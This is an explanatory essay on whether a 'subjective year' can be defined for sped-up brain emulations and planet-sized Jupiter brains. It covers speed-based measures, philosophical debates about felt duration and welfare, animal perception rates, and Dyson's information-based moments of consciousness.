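# Can a subjective year be defined for a vastly enlarged mind by the value of experience?

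## What is a subjective year, and why is it hard to define for a Jupiter brain?

A subjective year is the amount of experience, on whatever measure, that a person has in one ordinary year. Philosophers and futurists use the term for minds that might one day run on computers. Such a mind could have far more or far less experience than a human being in one year of clock time, the time on a clock that travels with the mind. The standard example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's mental life if such a simulation can be conscious. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain lives a thousand subjective years in one year of clock time.

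The unit is much harder to apply when a mind differs from a human one in size and design as well as speed. The extreme case is a Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer about the size of a giant planet that runs a single mind. One might measure its subjective years by its speed, by the information it processes, or by the value a person would place on its experiences. The choice of measure hardly matters for an ordinary person, but for a Jupiter brain the results can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

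### The same life, run faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky work through the easy case in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Their example is an upload (their word for an emulation) that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. It sees the physical world through a camera, slowed down by the same factor. If somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while the mug falls. One second of clock time is about 17 minutes for the upload. At a million times brain speed, a subjective year would take 31 seconds.

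Bostrom and Yudkowsky separate subjective time from a person's impression of it. Someone may believe that it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. A stimulant may make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has, yet on their account the brain's basic computations probably continue at nearly the old pace, and the mind just moves more quickly from one thought to the next. They set aside both judged duration, which is a person's belief or estimate about how much time has passed, and felt duration, which is how long the experience feels while it lasts. A patient in a dentist's chair can watch the clock, know that ten minutes have passed, and still feel them as long.

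The thousandfold case is easy because we get the figure of a thousand subjective years by matching one life against another. Suppose that the emulation of a woman's brain passes through exactly the states that her own brain would have passed through in a year of the same virtual surroundings, in the same order, but in eight and three-quarter hours. Every experience in the slow run then has a counterpart in the fast one, so we can conclude that the two runs contain the same amount of experience without a theory of what an amount of experience is.

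The match assumes that the amount of experience depends on the sequence of states and not on how quickly they follow each other. In the web forum thread *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), Tomasik accepted this for pleasure and pain. If a happiness algorithm takes twenty steps, he argued, running them matters equally at any speed. Pablo Stafforini had suggested in the same thread that a faster run only changes the density of the experience, or how much of it fits into a clock second. Someone who holds that a pain lasting a millisecond on the clock is tiny, whatever happens inside it, would have to explain why the sufferer, whose thoughts and complaints are the same in both runs, misjudges the pain in only one of them.

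### When the mind changes as well

We could now alter the emulation gradually without changing its speed. We could give it a hundred cameras to watch at once, a working memory that holds ten thousand items instead of a person's handful, and the ability to follow forty conversations at once and enjoy them all. At some point in this series, no stretch of the emulation's life would be a copy of a human year, so the matching method would no longer apply. An hour with a hundred cameras may hold more experience than an hour with two eyes, or the same amount spread over more detail. We can't determine which from the machine's speed, because that hasn't changed.

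The same problem arises for minds smaller than a human's. Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote the novelist Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" at very high speed would add up to any human insight. Vinge was concerned with intelligence, but his example also shows the limits of the subjective year as a unit. By the matching argument, a dog emulation running at a thousand times normal speed lives a thousand years of dog experience in one calendar year. The argument doesn't establish how many years of human experience that equals.

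### Where Jupiter brains come from

Jupiter brains entered the discussion through the extropians, technological optimists who debated on mailing lists in the 1990s how far minds could grow. They gave somewhat different accounts of the idea's origin. In August 1999, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg traced it to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run versions of himself. Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first to imagine a planet-sized mind. Bradbury (1999) replied that Henson claimed no ownership of the idea. The list member who had raised the matter remembered the phrase from Perry Metzger, and Sandberg gave Metzger probable credit for the term in a paper that December. Henson's scheme also differs from the later usage, which refers to an enlarged mind. His planet would run many separate human minds,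 and the subjective years of each would be easy to measure.

That December paper, Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), is the most careful early treatment. It covers the physical limits on density, speed, size, energy and communication for very large computers, and sketches three of them. Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), a manuscript he marked as unreviewed and in progress, describes a still larger machine that surrounds a star with nested shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. This design gets the most computation out of a star, while a Jupiter brain stays compact so that signals take less time to cross it.

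### One Jupiter brain in numbers

In May 1999 Yudkowsky posted fifteen half-joking questions to the extropians, including how long a unified thought would take to cross a Jupiter brain and how its reaction time would compare with a human's. Billy Brown (1999) answered the next day, starting from the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's designs, which he took to allow about 10^14 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per cubic centimetre. A sphere 100,000 km in diameter holds roughly 5 × 10^29 cubic centimetres. If a tenth of that volume does the computing, the total is about 10^43 MIPS, or 10^49 operations a second.

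Brown allowed about a second for an electrical signal to cross this sphere and less than ten seconds for information to spread through the whole system. Light would cross it in a third of a second.

For the human brain, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, considers it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Set side by side, the two minds look like this:

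| | Jupiter brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 km across | about 10 cm |
| Operations per second | 10^49 | 10^15 |
| Signal delay between distant parts | at least a third of a second | up to about a tenth of a second |
| Time for the whole system to take part | under ten seconds | a few tenths of a second |

The ratio of operations is 10^34. Brown himself got 10^35, because he used the roboticist Hans Moravec's lower figure for the brain.

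Neither number in the ratio is very reliable. Brown's comes from a quick calculation in an email, and the machine may not hold together. Sandberg's formula implies that a solid ball of diamond collapses under its own weight beyond a radius of about 9,760 km, so a ball five times as wide would need an average density about a fifth of diamond's, or some active support. Sandberg's own Jupiter brain, Zeus, is much smaller, with a radius of 9,000 km. He also arrived at 10^49 operations a second, but by a different route, and warned that the figure could be twelve orders of magnitude too low, so his agreement with Brown looks like luck.

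The estimate for the human brain is hardly more certain. The method Carlsmith trusts most gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s (floating point operations per second), and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at less than 10%. His estimate is for matching what the brain can do, and a computer might do that while working quite differently inside. Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has a clear meaning, and compares the question with asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Copying the brain's own workings may take far more computing. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for emulation at three levels of detail. With Brown's figure held fixed, the ratio of computing between the two minds could therefore lie anywhere from 10^24 to 10^36. Converting that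 ratio into subjective years would also require showing that experience grows in proportion to computing.

The delays make it even clearer that a Jupiter brain is not a sped-up person. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 km before light-speed delays slowed it down. Brown's sphere is more than three times that wide. Sandberg thinks larger minds might stay unified through layers, in which fast local systems do most of the processing and slower high-level ones intervene to regulate them, much as human reflexes and perception already act ahead of conscious thought. In Zeus the local parts switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, and a signal between distant parts takes tens of billions of times as long, whereas in a human brain the ratio is around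 one. So the parts of a Jupiter brain may be enormously faster than neurons while the mind as a whole is slower than a person, and it does not replay a human life at any speed.

### What the unit is for

We need the term outside the easy case only if we need to compare such minds. One use for it is to state lifespans. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the magazine *Extropy* (1994), speculated that uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective experience. Clock time is useless for such a claim because an upload running at 260 times human speed, one of Hanson's examples, would reach its thousandth subjective year in under four calendar years.

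Another use is comparing welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human's. Anyone weighing such claims will want to know, among other things, how much each mind experiences in a year. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether, if a fast AI and a human are both in pain, it is more urgent to relieve the AI because each second of delay means a longer stretch of suffering for it.

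Bostrom and Yudkowsky also raise a legal version of the problem, in which an upload commits a crime and a court sentences it to four years in prison. If the upload runs at a thousand times brain speed, four years on the clock are four thousand subjective years, and four subjective years take about 35 hours. They propose that when the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective duration is what counts, which would mean counting the sentence in subjective years. They say openly that they do not argue for this principle. A contributor to Tomasik's thread offered an argument from special relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much time passes between two events, so a total of pain measured in "objective" time would depend on the observer. This argument works against using a clock on the courtroom wall, but not against using one that travels with the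 prisoner, because all observers agree on that clock's reading. Matching experiences gives the principle better support, because an upload that has lived through every day of a four-year sentence has served four years.

A court that accepts the principle still cannot apply it to a Jupiter brain. Suppose the sentence is four years. If the court counts a human year's worth of operations as a year, a Jupiter brain running at 10^34 times the human rate serves its sentence in about 10^-26 seconds, less time than light needs to cross a proton. If the court instead goes by the pace of the mind as a whole, and treats ten seconds for the Jupiter brain as three tenths of a second for a person, the sentence lasts more than 130 years. Both results follow from Brown's example, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

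### Three tests for a definition

A definition must meet at least three conditions to serve these uses. These conditions come from the uses, and none of the works above lists them together.

1. It gives a human being one subjective year per year. Some human years are duller than others, and people sleep through about a third of each, so the condition concerns a typical year and allows some variation around it. A definition on which ordinary adults live forty subjective years in one, or a week, has changed the subject.
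2. It adds up over successive periods. If one stretch of a mind's experience lasts *a* subjective years and the next lasts *b*, the two together last *a* + *b*. Without this a court could lengthen or shorten a sentence just by dividing it into terms, and a lifespan would depend on how often someone stopped to count.
3. It applies to unlike minds. It has to yield a number for a dog, a person with a hundred cameras for eyes and a Jupiter brain, including minds whose experiences have no human twin.

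Clock time meets all three conditions as stated. It gives everybody one year per year, its intervals add up, and it applies to anything that can carry a clock. It fails only because it also gives one year to the sped-up emulation that has lived through a thousand, so any measure that meets the three conditions must also be checked against that case.

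## Can a subjective year be read off the speed at which a mind runs?

Clock time gives the wrong answer for a sped-up emulation, and the simplest fix is to multiply it by the emulation's speed. On this definition, a mind that runs at *r* times the human rate for *t* clock years lives *r* × *t* subjective years. If its speed varies, the total is the integral ∫ *r*(*t*) d*t*, so the subjective years from successive periods add up. A human has a speed of 1 and lives one subjective year per clock year, and an emulation running at a thousand times brain speed lives a thousand.

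The definition requires a mind to have a single speed, and a Jupiter brain may not have one. It also requires a faster mind to have more experience per second of clock time. Writers on digital minds often assume this, as Shulman and Bostrom do when they argue that such minds could have superhuman welfare. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that nobody has given a good reason to assume this, at least for pleasure and pain.

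### Simone's life in an hour

Mogensen first presents the case for measuring subjective time by the speed at which a mind runs, which he later argues against. In his thought experiment, tiny probes record all of a woman's neural activity from birth, down to the molecules. After the woman, Simone, dies, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times at different speeds. He asks us to assume that such a simulation can be conscious. Every run then performs the same computations and produces the same experiences in the same order, though one finishes within an hour and another takes decades.

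Suppose Simone lived for eighty years and the fast run takes an hour. The run goes about 700,000 times as fast as she did, so a toothache that bothered her for a whole day lasts about an eighth of a second. The simulated woman still lies awake with it and rings the dentist in the morning. If we went by the clock, she would have suffered a 700,000th as much as Simone. Many people find this incredible. They think that the part of a life's welfare that depends on how the life feels is the same in every run, and that the best explanation is that subjective duration is what counts.

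Kalish's master's thesis, *The Subject in Subjective Time*, applies the intuition to our own lives with a game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Someone lifts a headset off you, and you remember that you are in an arcade and that your whole life so far was a game lasting a few minutes. Few of us would conclude that our joys and griefs had amounted to only a few minutes' worth. Kalish worries that the intuition may come from an unreliable source, because a player who woke up with false memories of a long life would feel the same shock. But that player would only remember decades of experiences, whereas the first player actually had them. Both spent the same few minutes in the game, so if they felt equally good on average, someone who measures experience by clock time must give their experiences equal weight.

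Kalish argues that experience has to keep pace with the mental functions that go with it, because the alternative is absurd. If we slowed down all of a person's mental functions but not her experience, she would experience a conversation before anybody had spoken to her. If we sped up the functions but not the experience, the conversation would be over before she experienced it. So for Simone, the simulated woman, the speed of the simulation is the right speed to use, if any is.

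### Lives that nobody can tell apart

Mogensen grants that if Simone and her copies had equally good lives, this would favour subjective duration, but he denies that we know they did. One reason to think their lives were equally good is that they are indistinguishable from the inside, and Mogensen asks what "indistinguishable from the inside" means.

A person who has been in pain for six minutes may be unable to tell her situation from that of someone who has been in pain for one minute and has false memories of the other five. But she could have told the difference earlier. So we have to compare the two experiences moment by moment, which requires deciding which moments correspond. If we pair them by the clock, Simone's lives are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes after the start the Simone in the fast run is thirteen and the original Simone is a newborn. If we pair them by age, the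 lives match, but then we have assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

A neutral rule would count two experiences as indistinguishable if there is any way to pair their moments one to one so that the subject cannot tell paired moments apart. Mogensen's counterexample is a very simple mind with no memory beyond a buffer of a few milliseconds, which feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. If the same mind felt the same pain for two seconds instead, the function *f*(*t*) = 2*t* would pair every moment of the shorter pain with one moment of the longer, and paired moments would be exactly alike. The rule therefore counts the two pains as indistinguishable, even though the two-second pain is surely worse.

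The example refutes the principle that indistinguishable experiences are always equally bad, but it is a weaker objection to defining a subjective year by speed. Suppose the mind renews its memory buffer every five milliseconds, or 200 times in one second and 400 times in two. Multiplying clock time by speed also makes the longer pain twice as long, because the mind runs at the same rate for twice the time. The example would conflict with the speed definition only if the mind ran more slowly during the longer pain, spreading 200 renewals over two seconds. It is then no longer obvious that the longer pain is worse, and whether it is worse is the point in dispute.

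### Does a computation need time?

Another argument for equal lives comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves from one configuration to the next by fixed rules, and the model does not specify how long it spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this sort, the fast and slow runs are the same computation, so speed should make no difference to how the life feels.

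Mogensen thinks that this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long objected that it leaves out time, even though thinking happens in real time. Its defenders usually reply that we can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. If both sides regard the timeless model as incomplete, we can't use its timelessness to show that time is irrelevant.

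A reader of the working paper replied that the argument doesn't need Turing machines. The reader described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other, and argued that any plausible theory should find as much pleasure and pain in one as in the other. Mogensen answered that experience unfolds in time, so a description of the brains that leaves out time is incomplete in the same way as a Turing machine. This answer seems too quick, because the fact that experience takes time doesn't settle whether taking longer makes more of it. A calculation also unfolds in time, but running it more slowly doesn't add any sums.

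The same reader limited the claim to pleasure and pain. Someone who wants to marry, have children and see less suffering in the world has no stronger claim to these things just because she thinks twice as fast as her neighbour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, doubling the speed at which a person thinks may barely change her welfare.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, points out that physical time also causes trouble for the view that computation alone fixes experience. It repeats a puzzle from Shiller's earlier work, in which an operator pauses a computation in the middle of an experience for a thousand years. Does the experience stretch over the whole thousand years, or does the subject feel nothing in that time?

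The puzzle bears directly on Simone, although Campero and colleagues do not apply it to her. We can slow a simulation by lengthening the wait between steps, so a slow run is much like a fast run with a short pause after every step. If a pain does not grow while the computer stands idle for a thousand years, it is hard to see why it should grow during a trillion shorter pauses. A comment under Mogensen's own summary of his paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, makes a similar point about hardware. A lower clock speed makes a processor wait longer between signals but doesn't slow the signals themselves, and the commenter thought the wait should matter no more than a spell of unconsciousness.

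Someone who measures the length of an experience by clock time could answer that the experience persists through the pause, as the picture on a liquid crystal screen persists until the next refresh. Mogensen mentions this as one way human perception might work. If the paused computer worked this way too, it would be in pain for a thousand years while doing nothing.

Campero and colleagues also report the view that correct timing can be part of a computing task. A program that controls a car's brakes fails if it gives the right answer a second late. If the brain's tasks are like this, a fast run and a slow run may not be the same computation, and the argument for equal lives loses a premise. But Simone's virtual surroundings speed up along with her, so every signal still arrives on time relative to every other. The objection therefore requires the much stronger claim that some absolute durations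 matter, for example that a conscious state must last a certain number of milliseconds on the clock. Campero and colleagues take the timing problem as a reason for a richer notion of computation, and they do not think it rules out conscious computers.

### What makes an experience feel long?

Mogensen's main objection, which does not depend on Simone, is that we have only a hazy idea of what it is for an experience to feel long. He thinks we may lose our confidence that this feeling matters once we understand it better. Psychologists have mostly studied how long people judge something to have lasted. When they do ask how fast time seems to pass, the answers are unrelated to the same people's estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute, though the two are correlated over longer periods.

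A sped-up mind would perceive its world at its own normal pace, as we do, so time would not feel slow to it. Mogensen therefore looks for whatever changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level might differ between kinds of mind. He examines two theories of what this could be and considers both plausible.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips theorize that we experience the duration of outside events relative to our own stream of thought, so events seem to last longer when danger speeds up our thinking. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Phillips appears to hold that we are directly aware of our thoughts going faster, while Arstila thinks we notice it through what we can do, such as shifting attention or starting a new action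 more often than usual.

Suppose the student had also broken a wrist. Mogensen thinks the pain would not have been worse just because more thoughts went by during each second of it. Fast thinking may well make the pain more intense, if the student dwells on it or expects it to get worse, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense. Mogensen sees no reason to care about the speed of thought as such, except that someone has told us that felt duration consists in it.

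The theory also lacks a unit of mental activity. Phillips writes of unusually large amounts of mental activity in a given period, and we can perhaps compare such amounts well enough among human beings. Mogensen likens comparing them between very different minds to deciding whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The density of information might supply a unit, but the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has criticised several attempts to use it.

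### Counting frames

Carla Merino-Rajme, another philosopher, holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. Each frame feels like one unit of duration, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Some evidence for frames comes from an illusion in films, where wheels often seem to turn backwards because the camera records them only at intervals. People can see the same illusion on a real spinning disk in steady light.

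Mogensen also describes an experiment by Herzog and colleagues (2020), who showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When three offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were much closer together. This is easier to explain if the brain handles visual information in batches of about 450 milliseconds than if it updates its picture continuously. The evidence is disputed, and a critical review by White (2018) found it unpersuasive.

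Mogensen rejects the argument that, because a frame of pain is the basic unit of pain, twice as many frames make twice as much pain by definition. He replies that a mind without frames seems possible. If we counted its unbroken stream of experience from waking to sleeping as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Counting no frames, or infinitely many, gives results just as absurd. So we need some other reason to care how many frames a pain fills, and he considers two.

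A mind with a higher frame rate might feel peaks of pain that a lower frame rate would average out. Some philosophers think that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity, and that a pain has intensity 8 in one instant and 2 in the next. If a mind feels the two instants separately, their total badness is 64 + 4 = 68. If it blurs them into a pain of intensity 5 throughout, the total is 25 + 25 = 50. The faster mind is worse off, but only because the pain varies. Frame rate makes no difference to a constant pain, so this explanation is not general enough.

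The other reason would cover constant pains too. It assumes that we are unconscious in the gaps between frames, without noticing it. Let each frame of pain last *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds. Pain then fills a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. If the frame rate rises while each frame keeps its length, the gaps shrink and pain fills more of the time, which is surely worse. But the gaps can't shrink below zero. At that point pain fills all of the time, and the increase is

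1 ÷ *x*/(*x* + *y*) = (*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If conscious frames last 20 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 80, a faster frame rate could make a pain at most five times as bad. A millionfold increase would be possible only if conscious frames filled a millionth of our waking lives, or about six hundredths of a second in a sixteen-hour day. Mogensen adds that this explanation doesn't support felt duration, since the pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

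A sped-up emulation would not get even the fivefold increase. The derivation assumes that frames have a fixed length, but in Simone's fast run everything happens 700,000 times as fast, so the frames shrink along with the gaps between them. Pain therefore fills the same fraction of each clock second as it did in the original Simone, and if that fraction is what matters, speeding her up adds nothing.

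The limit depends on frames having some length. Michael St. Jules pointed out in reply to Mogensen's summary that instantaneous frames would have no length to add up, so we could only count them, and twice as many would mean twice as much pain, without limit. Mogensen said he would have to think more about this. If we went by clock time instead, a lifetime of instantaneous frames would add up to zero and contain no pain. But there is little reason to believe that conscious frames are instantaneous.

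Kalish doubts that frames could explain subjective time anyway. If the frame rate rose while the mental functions behind a conversation kept their old pace, the person would experience the same conversation in finer detail, but not more conversation per minute. A higher frame rate speeds up experience only when thinking speeds up as well, so Kalish returns to the theory that subjective time depends on the speed of thought and defends a version of it.

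### Pain that happens to someone

The defence begins by distinguishing two kinds of thought. If we could speed up a person's thoughts one at a time, her mind would seem to race at first, but eventually the world around her would seem to slow down instead. Kalish suggests that we would by then have reached the thoughts that do the perceiving, which in some sense are the person. Mogensen's example of a mind racing during a pain would therefore involve only thoughts of the other kind.

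Kalish connects this with two ways of thinking about wellbeing. On the "container view", wellbeing is a quantity in the universe, and people contain it. If *E*(*t*) is how good or bad someone feels at clock time *t*, the total is ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*, so a pain that lasts longer by the clock is more pain. On the "subject view", wellbeing matters because it is good or bad for someone, so the total also depends on how much of the subject a feeling happens to. If *T*(*t*) is how far the subject's stream of thought has advanced by clock time *t*, and *T*′(*t*) is the rate at which it advances, the total is ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*.

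For Simone this formula gives the result that most people want. Let her life last *L* years and run it at *r* times normal speed. At clock time *t* the fast run has reached the feeling *E*(*rt*), its subject is advancing at the rate *r*, and the run ends at *L*/*r*. If we substitute *u* = *rt*, the total is

∫₀^(*L*/*r*) *E*(*rt*) *r* d*t* = ∫₀^*L* *E*(*u*) d*u*,

which is the same for every speed. Without the factor *r*, the fast run would contain only 1/*r* as much pleasure and pain as the original life. The factor is also the speed that appears in the definition of the subjective year, so if the subject view is right, that definition measures something that matters for welfare.

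In discussion, Mogensen objected to Kalish that it isn't obvious that we are our thoughts. We might just as well be our feelings, in which case there is no separate subject who could have more or less of a feeling. Kalish takes this seriously and turns to how we measure mental events. Suppose that a brain processes a fixed amount of a hormone, and that we then run the brain at half speed. If we recorded the amount in process at each instant and added up the records, we would wrongly conclude that the slow brain had processed twice as much, even though the number of molecules is the same. Adding up snapshots of a feeling over clock time may be the same mistake.

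The comparison works if having an experience is like going through a series of steps. It works less well if a pain is more like the warmth of a room, which lasts but has no steps. Kalish lists static mental states among the possible counterexamples and says the account still feels incomplete.

Speed could remain a useful measure of subjective years even if Mogensen is right about welfare. Hanson's guess about how many subjective years an upload could stay sane concerned wear on a mind, which should depend on how much the mind has been through. An emulation running at a thousand times brain speed does a thousand years' worth of learning and remembering in one year, however good or bad it feels.

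### Fast and slow animals

Animals are the only minds we can study whose speeds might differ much from ours. The philosopher Jason Schukraft surveyed the evidence in 2020 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how much weight to give the welfare of different species. In his summary, Mogensen calls that survey a huge inspiration for his paper.

Schukraft identified thirteen measures that might track how fast an animal experiences the world. Some concern the nervous system, such as the distance between neurons, and others concern behaviour or how finely the senses divide up time. He estimated that typical rates of experience differ across species by at most a factor of 100, with humans roughly in the middle, so an animal is unlikely to experience the world more than ten times faster or slower than we do. He thought there was about a 70% chance that morally relevant differences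 exist at all.

Researchers have the widest range of data on critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. It is about 60 flashes a second (60 Hz) in humans. Mogensen gives 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies, while the leatherback turtle's rate is only 15 Hz. If we took these figures as the speeds at which minds run, a flycatcher would live 2.4 subjective years in every clock year, and a leatherback turtle three months.

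A flycatcher can see gaps between flashes that we miss, but this doesn't show that it has more experience in a second, because an animal can react to fine timing without being conscious of it. For example, a person pulls her hand off a hot stove before she feels the pain. The measure also covers only sight, which puts bats and other animals that depend on different senses at a disadvantage. And it varies oddly between similar animals, from 27 Hz in trout to 72 Hz in salmon. If it measured the speed of a mind, a salmon would live nearly three subjective years for every one of a trout's. Schukraft thought there was about a 40% chance that it roughly tracks subjective time, and then only in animals that live in bright places, rely mainly on sight and behave flexibly.

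People commonly report that time slows down when they are frightened. Mogensen cites an experiment by Stetson and colleagues (2007), who found that the time resolution of people's vision did not improve during a frightening free fall. Either the slowing is an illusion of memory, or subjective time can change without a change in the time resolution of vision.

Suppose, though, that some animals do have faster experiences. Schukraft argued that the difference in speed should count, by analogy with intensity. If two people receive the same electric shock and one feels it more, what matters is how strong the pain feels to each, and Schukraft thinks we should treat its length the same way. Mogensen replies in his summary that the analogy supports a weaker conclusion. When someone touches a hot stove, we care how intense the pain is, not how hot the stove is. Likewise, we care how long the pain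 lasts, not how long the hand was on the stove, but we can still time the pain with a clock. He puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species in the rate of experience at 10 to 30%. He is more doubtful than Schukraft that such differences matter, but no more doubtful that they exist.

Even one human being has several rates. Flicker fusion at 60 Hz suggests a frame of about 17 milliseconds. The brain's alpha rhythm, which some researchers link to the frame rate of perception, runs at 8 to 12 cycles a second and suggests about 100 milliseconds. The experiment with the lines suggests 450 milliseconds. The choice of rate hardly matters when we compare one person with another, because everybody's rates are in roughly the same proportions, but the proportions in a Jupiter brain are very different.

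### How fast is a Jupiter brain?

If the parts of Brown's sphere switch as quickly as those of Sandberg's Zeus, in about a picosecond, they are a billion times as fast as a neuron, which takes about a millisecond to fire. If that is the relevant speed, the Jupiter brain lives a billion subjective years in each year of clock time.

The Jupiter brain is three or four times slower than a person if we measure speed by the signal delay across the whole mind, so it lives at most 0.3 subjective years per calendar year. If we go by the time in which the whole system can take part in something, it is about thirty times slower and lives 0.03 subjective years, or eleven days.

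| Rate of the mind | Human brain | Jupiter brain | Subjective years per clock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching of the smallest parts | 1 millisecond | 1 picosecond | 1,000,000,000 |
| Signal between distant parts | 0.1 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 0.3 |
| Whole system taking part | 0.3 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.03 |

The middle row depends heavily on the figure used for humans. Signals travel along human nerve fibres at about 0.5 to 120 metres a second, so they take between a fifth of a second and less than a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. The Jupiter brain would live about seven subjective months per year if we took the slowest fibres as the standard, and less than a day if we took the fastest.

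Better engineering would not remove the delay. More cables would increase the Jupiter brain's bandwidth, which is how much data a connection can carry per second, but would not remove its latency, which is how long a message takes to arrive. A ship full of hard drives, for example, has high bandwidth but takes a long time to deliver its data. No signal travels faster than light, so a question sent from one side of the sphere to the other would take at least two thirds of a second to get an answer.

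That delay is very long for parts that can run so fast. At Brown's density, a litre of the Jupiter brain performs about 10^22 operations a second, ten million times as many as a human brain. An emulation that used the whole litre to run at ten million times human speed would live through 77 days before it got a reply from another emulation on the far side, though each message could contain a library's worth of text.

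With enough bandwidth, the Jupiter brain doesn't have to finish one thought before it starts the next. Suppose that a thought involving the whole sphere takes ten seconds and that a new one starts every microsecond. Ten million thoughts are then in progress at any time, and a million finish every second. We could call this mind slow, because each thought takes ten seconds, or fast, because it completes so many. Arstila and Phillips's theory doesn't settle which description is right, because the mind has "more thought per second" but also responds slowly to outside events.

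The subject view also requires deciding what counts as the subject. If the subject is the mind as a whole, its stream of thought advances more slowly than ours. If each litre has its own stream, there may be an immense number of fast subjects, and their years are not years of a single life. Sandberg's layered design would allow many rates in between.

None of this arises for Simone, because speeding up her simulation multiplies every rate in it by the same factor. The switching of the parts, the exchange of signals and the pace of whole thoughts all give the same number of subjective years. A Jupiter brain has no such common factor. If it feels a pain for one minute on the clock, the pain lasts about two subjective seconds measured by the pace of its whole thoughts and 1,900 subjective years measured by the switching of its parts. Averaging the two would require weights, and if we weighted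 each rate by how much processing happens at that rate, we would be measuring processing as well as speed.

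## Can it be counted in information processed?

A Jupiter brain has no single speed, but we could compare how much processing it does with how much a person does. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Time without end* (1979), included both subjective time and information in one calculation but kept them as separate quantities. The simplest later proposals use information to measure subjective time.

### Dyson's moments of consciousness

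Dyson asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a body and not on its material, so life could move into whatever form suits the cold. He also proposed a scaling law. Suppose we copy a creature quantum state by quantum state, but multiply every energy in the copy, and the temperature of its surroundings, by the same factor λ. In quantum theory, energy is proportional to frequency, so everything in the copy happens at λ times the original rate. Dyson hypothesized that the copy would be alive and subjectively identical to the original. At λ = 0.1, it would have the same thoughts ten times more slowly.

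Dyson conceded that no experiment could yet test this. His law also doesn't apply to a single animal as it warms and cools. A lizard's metabolism changes exponentially with temperature, while Dyson's law is linear and compares different copies of a creature, each adapted to its own temperature.

If the law holds, subjective time runs in proportion to temperature. For a creature with temperature θ(*t*) at clock time *t*, it is

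*u*(*t*) = *f* ∫₀^*t* θ(*t*′) d*t*′.

The constant *f* is 1/300 per kelvin per second, so a creature at 300 K (27 °C) experiences one unit of subjective time each second. Dyson called these units "moments of consciousness" and took a human one to last about a second. A human year contains about 31.5 million of them. A copy of a person adapted to 3 K would need a hundred seconds for each moment, and so a century to live one subjective year.

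Only waking time counts toward subjective time. Dyson imagined a society whose temperature and fraction of time spent awake both fall as *t*^(−3/8). Their product, which sets the rate of subjective time, falls as *t*^(−3/4), so subjective time grows without limit, as *t*^(1/4). The society's power use falls as *t*^(−9/8), so the total energy it uses is finite. Sandberg reports a later objection that an accelerating expansion of the universe would probably spoil this plan, but the definition of subjective time doesn't depend on whether the plan works.

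Dyson's other quantity, *Q*, is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that a creature produces in one moment of consciousness, expressed in bits. He estimated it for a human being from body heat. A person gives off about 200 watts, or 200 joules per one-second moment. One bit of entropy corresponds to *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 300 K that is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules,

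so *Q* is 200 ÷ (2.9 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^22 bits. Dyson rounded this to 10^23.

He called *Q* the creature's "complexity". The information a creature processes over its life is *Q* × *u*, where *u* is its subjective time. One creature can therefore process far more information than another in the same subjective time, as his figures for humanity show. He gave the whole species a *Q* of 10^33 bits, ten billion times a person's, but he did not conclude that humanity lives ten billion years in every calendar year. The species lives through one moment per second, as each of its members does.

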